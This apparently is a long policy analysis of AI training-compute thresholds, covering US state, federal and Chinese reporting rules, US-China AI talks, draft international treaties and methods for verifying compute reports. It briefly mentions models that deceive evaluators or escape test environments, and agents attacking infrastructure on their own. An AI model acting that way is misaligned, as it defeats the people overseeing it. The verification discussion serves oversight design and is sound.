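New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

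### Executive Order 14110 and what replaced it

The United States had a broader federal rule for about fifteen months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological models) had to tell the government about their training activities, how they protected the model from theft, and its safety test results.

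The order also required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 FLOP per second. About 100,000 H100 chips reach that speed, and they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for models, in about a month. But the order didn't specify a number format, and with 8-bit numbers 50,000 chips would have been enough to reach the hardware threshold.

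This made the order the only one of these rules to require totals as well as information about single runs. It also came closest to cross-border reporting, because it instructed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their chips. The US government would have learned about some foreign training runs on American companies' machines without needing any foreign government's agreement, but not about runs on other machines.

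Much of this reporting never became routine. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A new president can cancel an executive order without a vote in Congress, and a foreign government would have to consider that before relying on American reporting.

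No general federal duty has replaced it. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 article on the US-China incident channel, says that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, had stalled in Congress. The main federal agency for testing AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Even with a reporting duty, the government would have few people to examine the reports.

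The federal government instead has a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) In it, the companies say they believe that each of them "should" implement four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares this wording with the agreements that the US government negotiates with companies over foreign investment, which by law must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Its author, who worked on such agreements, points out that a company can't break a promise to believe something. The one firm commitment he finds is that the companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards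 and best practices.

According to Lee and Hedlin, the accord commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to report anything to a regulator. The administration's new "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways for companies to report incidents to the government. It has no regulatory powers, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding.

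### China's rules

In China, a company's duties depend mainly on whether it provides a generative AI service to the public in the mainland, technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. If it does, it may have to pass a security assessment and file information with the authorities before launch. After launch, it has to control harmful content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

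China's rules apply to a company once it offers a service to the public, but regulators can then examine how it trained the model. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since 2023, let them inspect training data and algorithms and regulate how developers prepare and label the data. In this respect, Chinese officials can see more than Californian ones. However, these duties apply to a small public chatbot but not to a model trained with 10^27 FLOP that a company uses only internally. Zhao adds that releasing a model's parameters for anyone to download may not clearly count as providing a service, so it is uncertain whether the rules cover some of China's most capable models.

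China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 goes further by addressing models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, and by recommending that developers check models' safety while training them. But Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access during training.

Lee and Hedlin write that the Chinese government has ample authority over technology companies but no central body to apply it to AI safety. At least four agencies share oversight, and some lack the technical skill to evaluate an advanced model. Many of the most experienced experts work at private research institutes, which cannot require companies to share internal records. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so the government may know more than the written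 rules require companies to report.

The two governments couldn't currently exchange training compute figures just by forwarding what their companies already file. Similarly, Lee and Hedlin argue that the leading companies in both countries don't currently provide the information needed for an exchange about incidents.

### What Washington and Beijing tell each other

US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, names US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng as the dialogue's leaders. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. China's state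 news agency, Xinhua, describes the dialogue's subject as "AI-related risks and benefits", and its *Urgent* (2026) put the next round in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the same timetable from the White House.

The incident channel is for emergencies. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who worries that AI agents could break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own. The government whose company ran the agents would need a way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. A channel could help, but the two sides had not publicly settled what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. An investor interviewed for the article asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in,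 or a market crash.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November US-China AI dialogue by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the two sides first agree on what a major risk or a serious loss of control is. It suggests that they then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report, and that they finally involve more countries. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

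Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

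The promised second round of the dialogue seems to be separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as its date. Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November after the leaders had met, still described the next round as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced whether officials had met, so it is unclear whether the round took place.

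None of these accounts includes compute figures. The two governments could be exchanging some privately, but that would be surprising while they are still working out what counts as an incident. Zhao expects wider cooperation to remain difficult because AI safety is so closely tied to competition over chips and computing power.

The US government gets some information about Chinese compute through trade. Chinese companies need a licence to buy Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip the US allows them, and Bessent said in November that they were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry. This information covers imports, but not how many chips China makes itself or what its companies do with them, and licence applications will reveal less as China relies more on its own chips.

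### No regulator above states

If the European Commission doubts a developer's claim that its model took 9×10^24 FLOP to train, it can demand the documentation, test the model and fine the company. Developers know this before they report, so they have a reason to be honest. California's penalties are much smaller, but the state's attorney general can still sue. Developers also have some protection, because regulators must keep trade secrets confidential and don't build competing models.

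A government that receives a figure from a rival government has no such powers. If the US or China doubts the other's figure, it can ask again, rely on its intelligence services, or retaliate, for example by leaving the agreement. The recipient is also a competitor, and nothing stops it from using an accurate figure to plan its own next training run. The Chinese commentary's proposal of consequences for failing to report an incident faces the same problem, because the two states would have to impose those consequences on each other. The recipient of an international compute report would therefore need some way to check it, and the report would need limits on what it reveals. Domestic laws can offer only part of a model for either.

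## What would an international agreement use a compute threshold for?

No international agreement with a compute threshold exists yet, but researchers have drafted several. In the mildest drafts, a developer planning a training run above the threshold must tell a regulator and let it test the model. In others, the developer may continue only if the tests go well, and in the strictest, it may not train the model at all. The drafts also differ on who sees the compute figures, who can change the threshold, and what happens to a state that breaks the rules.

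### Reporting and oversight

The gentlest approach builds on national rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have companies tell their own government before they start a very large run, and later also submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. Government AI safety institutes would test the models. An International AI Agency would then turn the national rules into common standards and check that states and companies keep to them. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and would inspect data centres only much later. (The IAEA itself took thirteen years to agree on its model agreement for inspections.)

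Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and expects it to rise so that it always covers only a few of the largest models. This suits his aim of giving governments advance notice of each new generation of models. As with any rising threshold, though, models with particular dangerous capabilities would increasingly fall below it, and Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a lot.

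States that didn't comply would lose access to advanced chips. Belfield calls this a Secure Chips Agreement and compares it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. Losing access would hurt quickly, because chips go out of date within a few years and companies in only five places (the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) control the most advanced steps in making them.

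Belfield thought an agency of US allies was more likely than one that included China, but without China the agency would give neither the US nor China any information about the other. The threat also works only on states that need foreign chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, but the low Chinese orders for Nvidia chips that Bessent described in 2026 suggest that the threat may already be weakening.

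In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify states instead of inspecting companies and data centres. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and cloud companies could turn away anyone without one. The organisation would check whether each state met international standards. To get a certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with states that lacked one, so if the US and China both joined, others would have a strong reason to follow. The organisation would probably need to see less of any one company's work than Belfield's agency would, which makes it easier for a wary state to accept but relies more on the state's honesty.

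### Pausing if the tests go badly

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop a model only if tests suggested it was too dangerous. They leave the compute threshold to the member states' AI safety institutes, which would set it, revise it, and decide how to count compute. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. Developers of models above the threshold would let public testers examine the models' internals at intervals during development, and auditors would look at the developers' security and how seriously their staff took safety. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure that development paused.

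Leading states may find this easier to accept than a cap because it restricts them little unless a test finds a problem. But it relies heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that tests can't currently certify a system as safe, so the institutes would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. They might also have full access only to models from their own countries. The US would then depend on China's verdict about Chinese models, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes would need to recognise each other's results. They add that China has no single official institute, though five Chinese organisations do similar work between them. They leave enforcement to the member states and list no penalties.

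### Caps

A cap bans AI development above a compute threshold even if no test has shown the system to be dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an early one in 2023 in their draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which has two thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as having outsiders audit their work. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would ban both civilian and military development. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of chips, and tell the UN Security Council if they suspected anyone of building highly dangerous AI. They would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the thresholds, and a future agency would eventually take over the reviews.

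The lower threshold is very low. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at 2×10^21 FLOP, and a single modern chip would reach 10^21 FLOP in about a month. The draft also provides little enforcement. It lists no sanctions, and any state could leave with six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were at stake.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades. Their agreement would divide training runs into three bands:

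- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, states must ban the run, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

People could keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

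A report on a run in the middle band would go to a Coalition Technical Body and include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors at the data centre would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, and would have to approve the run in writing before training began. (A note attached to the draft describes reporting without approval, but the article requires approval.) The technical body could ask for saved versions of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

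States would also report their hardware. Within 120 days they would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. Every 90 days they would send an updated list of these chips with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. These reports would contain far more information than a FLOP total. The technical body would also tell the US and China what it learned about declared runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking could leak sensitive information.

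The US and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other states might join later. Every member would have to agree to a decision, and any member could veto the technical body. In urgent cases the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Algorithmic progress might require lowering the cap, but these rules would make that hard because any member government comfortable with the old cap could refuse.

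A state that discovered an illegal run would have to halt and report it. Scher and colleagues also envisage sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a project. They expect that gathering chips in a few known places would deter cheating, because the chips would be easier to watch and to strike. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, and members would have to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building superintelligence.

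### How MIRI's team chose its numbers

The thresholds in these proposals span five orders of magnitude. Scholefield and colleagues point out that most are lower than the thresholds in existing laws. Their review also covers proposals by Tolga Bilge and the campaign group PauseAI. The times below assume that each chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Threshold | What happens above it | Time on 1,000 chips |
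|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP | Safety rules apply | 42 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor | 7 hours |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP | Only a joint international laboratory may train | 3 days |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Developers need a licence | 29 days |
| Miotti and Wasil; Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 29 days |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | Tests decide whether development continues | 9½ months |
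| Bilge | 2.5×10^25 FLOP | Ban | 2 years |
| Belfield | 10^26 FLOP | Developers notify, later also assess risks | 8 years |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains MIRI's choice of thresholds. MIRI would rather limit capabilities than compute, but testing a model after it is trained may be too late. It therefore had to guess how much compute is dangerous, and it admits that nobody knows. Scaling laws are little help because they predict a model's loss, and it is hard to tell which loss corresponds to an ability such as doing AI research without human help.

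MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. But braking delays a driver by only a few minutes, whereas a cap that is too low could deprive the world of useful AI for decades. MIRI recognises this but thinks a cap that is too high would be much worse.

MIRI's team also chose a low threshold because existing models were already so capable. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. Anecdotal evidence suggested that models were speeding up research inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automated research particularly worries MIRI because a ban on AI research would be harder to verify if many people had an AI that could do it. If the best models are already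 close to being dangerous, a cap at their level leaves no margin, so the team set it lower. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model not far behind the best in August 2025, took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24.

The team imagined a delay of one to two years before an agreement enters into force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match one of 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods. That is at least as much as DeepSeek-V3 took, so most of the margin would be gone before the cap applied to anyone. At sixteenfold a year, the median rate in the analysis of catch-up progress published by MIRI, the run would match one of 1.6×10^25 to 2.6×10^26 FLOP.

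The cap depends on a ban on research into better algorithms, which would reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. Scher and colleagues argue that without the ban, any tolerable inspection system would last only a few years. A single invention could cause much of the reduction at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

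MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble, and they rest on two assumptions. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. The second is that 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody would monitor runs, is too little even with methods that somebody discovers illegally afterwards.

The team chose 10^22 FLOP because models of that size had so far seemed harmless and hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach it. The same chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. Both times correspond to the chips' theoretical top speed with 16-bit numbers. At 4×10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the runs would take 18 days and almost five years.

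A violator would more likely link many small clusters or hide a large one. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably detect groups of sixteen chips, and that 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000. A lower cap protects better against algorithmic progress, but violations of it are easier to hide.

Belfield gives 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is twenty times a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and would take 1,000 chips about 19 months. Under the cap, people could still use the models they had, and a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be much better than one trained with the same compute in 2023, so the cap wouldn't necessarily return the world to the time before GPT-4. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, developers make up a factor of 20 in about 2.7 years, so they should have been able to match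 GPT-4 under the cap by the end of 2025. If it falls by a factor of sixteen each year, they would have managed it in little more than a year.

### Plan A and staged pauses

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different plan in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the strategy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the aim of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

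According to *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, each country would first publicly declare its computing infrastructure. The whole world would then stop all new training runs for a time, and chips could only run existing models. This stage needs no FLOP threshold, because inspectors only need to check whether a chip is training anything. Training would resume after long negotiations. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the plan's main pause comes when AI roughly matches top human experts, a level well above MIRI's cap. The group rejects a permanent halt because it expects one to collapse within a few years or decades, and because a secret project is more likely to succeed the longer the halt lasts.

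Under Plan A, each state would regulate its own companies and let the other states check, with no world regulator. About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare. Verification equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. Auditors would also watch the chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the US could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in audited sites, and China could be equally confident about American chips.

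The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of hardware. In a country with ten million chips, it would be 150,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* responds that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to stay hidden, and could hardly use the best legal models for its research without somebody noticing. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, having 30 times less means a delay of about three years, or longer if the project had to discover the better methods by itself.

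*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more basic problem with Plan A. The plan describes in great detail how to make compute visible to governments but, the critique argues, has no procedures for making decisions. Somebody would have to decide when training could resume and how fast it could go, and the US and China might well disagree. MIRI's draft does provide for such a disagreement, by keeping the existing limits in place until both governments agree to change them.

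### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a cap is that it would stop harmless work. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, by MIRI's estimate, and many models trained with that much compute would be harmless. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would remain available and that the technical body could grant exceptions. But even a French hospital that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP might need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The ban on research is even more intrusive. Scher and colleagues concede that it is controversial, but argue that if the agreement limited only compute, capabilities could still improve through better algorithms.

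Some critics fear that governments would police ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds that Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, so it would not affect phones and laptops. Linking many ordinary chips together works badly, and the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models. This response addresses the concern well for consumers but does little to address it for a university laboratory with a few dozen AI chips.

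A second group of critics thinks governments won't agree. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who consider treaties out of reach in the near future and would rather strengthen existing institutions and voluntary standards. Scher and colleagues accept that the US and Chinese governments are not currently worried enough to agree. They would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency, and move to the full agreement as political support grew. They would start preparing before that support exists, because in the meantime chips will spread and governments may build secret data centres.

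An agreement could also lock in the present leaders. Belfield expects his chip agreement to face the same criticism as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He thinks large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. He replies that any state could regain access to chips by complying, while the existing export controls give China no way to do so.

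This answer works less well for MIRI's agreement, where two governments hold vetoes and companies that trained large models before the deadline keep those models. Scher and colleagues say that the council could admit more states, and that members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The agreement would, however, narrow the gap between the two leading countries, because the US would give up its lead over China. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their plan.

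Poor design could also make a pause counterproductive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause may use up political support and give away a lead over other developers. Companies may also keep accumulating chips during the pause, making progress faster and more dangerous when training resumes. The author still thinks that even a crude slowdown is probably better than none. The concern about chips also applies to MIRI's cap, which lets states keep their chips, so they would still have them if the agreement collapsed.

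### The argument over pacing in 2026

In 2026 the heads of leading companies took up the idea of slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could learn much more than its training compute, but they work there by the company's choice. In that respect Amodei's first step is closer to Belfield's reporting and oversight than to a cap.

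Opponents of slowing down include "accelerationists", who want faster AI progress and, Semafor reports, dismiss the belief that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, a pause delays the benefits of AI for nothing. Kokotajlo replies that people who want those benefits have to avoid the risks first. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

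Others fear losing to a rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the US and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They want an agreement that covers every country because a unilateral pause would gain so little time. But such an agreement doesn't reassure a government that expects the other side to cheat.

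Politicians have not come close to adopting any of these designs. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments then announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limit on training. A few days later, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), published in a conference's proceedings in July, still said that the political will for its proposal did not exist. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

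If the two governments go further, declaring large data centres is probably the easiest place to start. Plan A begins with such a declaration, and Miotti and Wasil's treaty and MIRI's agreement both require one. It wouldn't commit either side to slowing down, and unlike a report on a training run, it wouldn't require a developer to hand over its code or data. Each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other's list.

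## How could one state check another's compute report?

Suppose a state declares two million AI chips in 40 data centres and one training run of 10^26 FLOP. A rival state will want to know whether there are undeclared chips or data centres, and whether the declared chips did anything that the report leaves out. Many national rules rely on developers' self-reports, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that these don't replace checks by outsiders.

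A state that wants to cheat will do it wherever detection is least likely, so a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. If a state's rival has a 95% chance of noticing undeclared work in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret one, a state that wants to cheat will build the secret one. Baker and colleagues add that narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones. A state can show that it carried out a particular training run by producing evidence of that run, but to show that it did nothing else, it has to account for all its chips.

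### The stock of chips

Inspectors can check a list of chips fairly easily if the state lets them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI survey by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes a register in which owners would record their chips and locations and update it after every sale. Inspectors would visit the data centres, look for a random sample of the listed chips, and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The sample can be small. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, checking 60 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the list contained ten thousand chips or a million. Detecting a 1% shortfall with the same confidence would take about 300 checks. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could set up such a register in less than a year.

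A sample can't reveal chips that the state left off the list. To find those, the rival has to compare the list with production and sales records. If the records show sales of 2.3 million chips and the list contains 2 million, the state has to explain what happened to the other 300,000, which may be broken, resold or hidden.

Records of new chips should be good because so few companies make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that no state could currently build a secret factory for such chips. It doesn't examine how the US and China would check that the other was tracking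 chips properly. As China makes more of its own chips, American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, or at least to Chinese records they could trust.

The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates from Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since the chips are unlikely to be all in one place. A million chips that each do 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

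Chips could also report their own location. A chip would send signed replies to servers around the world, and the delay would give its maximum distance from each server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method relies on a secret key stored in the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state. They estimate that chips with better security are at least two years away, and that it would then take more than another year for them to make up most of the stock.

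It may be faster to put a small secure processor next to each existing chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But somebody has to find the chips first, so this method can keep track of known chips but can't locate missing ones.

### Undeclared data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites because it needs a lot of cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images are reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The evidence for this limit is thin. A single project's software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may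 well do better than public research suggests.

Electricity records can narrow the search for AI data centres, which use a lot of power day and night, though cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A state can watch a rival by satellite without permission, but would usually need the rival's cooperation to see its electricity records.

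Whether a detection limit of 10,000 chips is low enough depends on the compute threshold. Satellites should be able to find most sites that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than nine months, but just 1,000 chips could complete a run at MIRI's proposed cap in a month. Satellites alone are therefore much better suited to verifying reports on the largest training runs than to verifying a low cap.

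These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think its rival can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they expect a site near 100,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in a month, to be difficult to conceal. They reviewed eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitoring known chips and less on finding unknown ones. They think successful verification depends on solving the problem of hidden capacity, which they expect to be the first problem to become unmanageable as algorithms improve.

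Scher and Thiergart would rely on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. They think a search may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips but is otherwise unlikely to help much. Koopmanschap and Barten partly agree, saying that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for hidden sites when the agreement began. Epoch AI's figures also suggest that owners are easier to find than buildings. It has traced more than three quarters of the world's chips to a company but has identified the data centres for only 15% of them, though it looked only for large data centres. Untracked chips would matter less as they aged, but better algorithms would partly offset this.

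A developer may also spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Combining reports from different companies would help detect such runs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) describes a proposal by the initiative's director, Robert Trager, for developers and cloud companies to report to an international body. Each cloud company would see only its own part of a run, but the international body could add the parts together, even across borders. To protect customers, Trager suggested that companies report only metadata where possible, meaning information about the computation rather than its content.

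### What the chips did

Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is calculating without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Most proposals therefore combine a complete record of how the chips were used over time with ways to test whether the entries are true.

The record works like a company's accounts. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator declares 45 million for training, 20 million for serving customers and 3 million for repairs and idle time, 4 million are unaccounted for. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, that is enough for 5.8×10^24 FLOP of undeclared work, more than DeepSeek-V3 took to train. The missing time may have an innocent explanation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the rival first ask for one. It could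 then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, ask the operator to pause some chips or impose a partial penalty.

#### Re-running samples

Inspectors can test a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer saves the model at regular intervals during training. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, train the saved version from the start of each one on the declared data with the declared code, and compare the result with the next saved version, which should be nearly the same. If 10% of the intervals were false, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

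Repeating 30 of a training run's 1,000 intervals takes 3% of the original compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would take 1,000 chips almost three months. If the intervals were a tenth as long, repeating 30 would take about nine days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many versions of the model. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to produce a convincing record of training that never happened, so inspectors would need additional tests.

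The inspectors also need a computer that both sides trust. The developer has to be sure that its model and data won't leak, and the inspectors have to be sure that the results are real. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues in the Oxford group, proposes a neutral data centre that both states would build, maintain and guard together. The data centre, which doesn't exist yet, would take in the developer's model and data and the inspectors' secret tests, and release only the results.

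#### Power sensors and network monitoring

Re-running a sample shows that the declared work produces the declared model, but not that the chips did nothing else. To detect other work, Baker and colleagues suggest sensors that measure the chips' power use. If the declared work took much longer than it should have, or the chips used more power than it required, the report is probably incomplete. To judge this, inspectors need to know how efficiently the chips could have done the work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

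Monitoring the network provides more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording timestamped hashes of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short string calculated from data. The same data always produce the same hash, but nobody can practically recover the data from the hash, so inspectors could keep the hashes without learning any secrets. If they later asked about a particular day, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched that day's traffic. It couldn't invent a new explanation afterwards, because different data would produce different hashes. The method covers only known data centres and doesn't establish whether the declared work was allowed.

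Devices that record data passing between individual servers would reveal more. Baker and colleagues think that engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but that the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips. Both sides would also have to examine the devices, since they could be used for spying or sabotage.

#### Attestation by the chip

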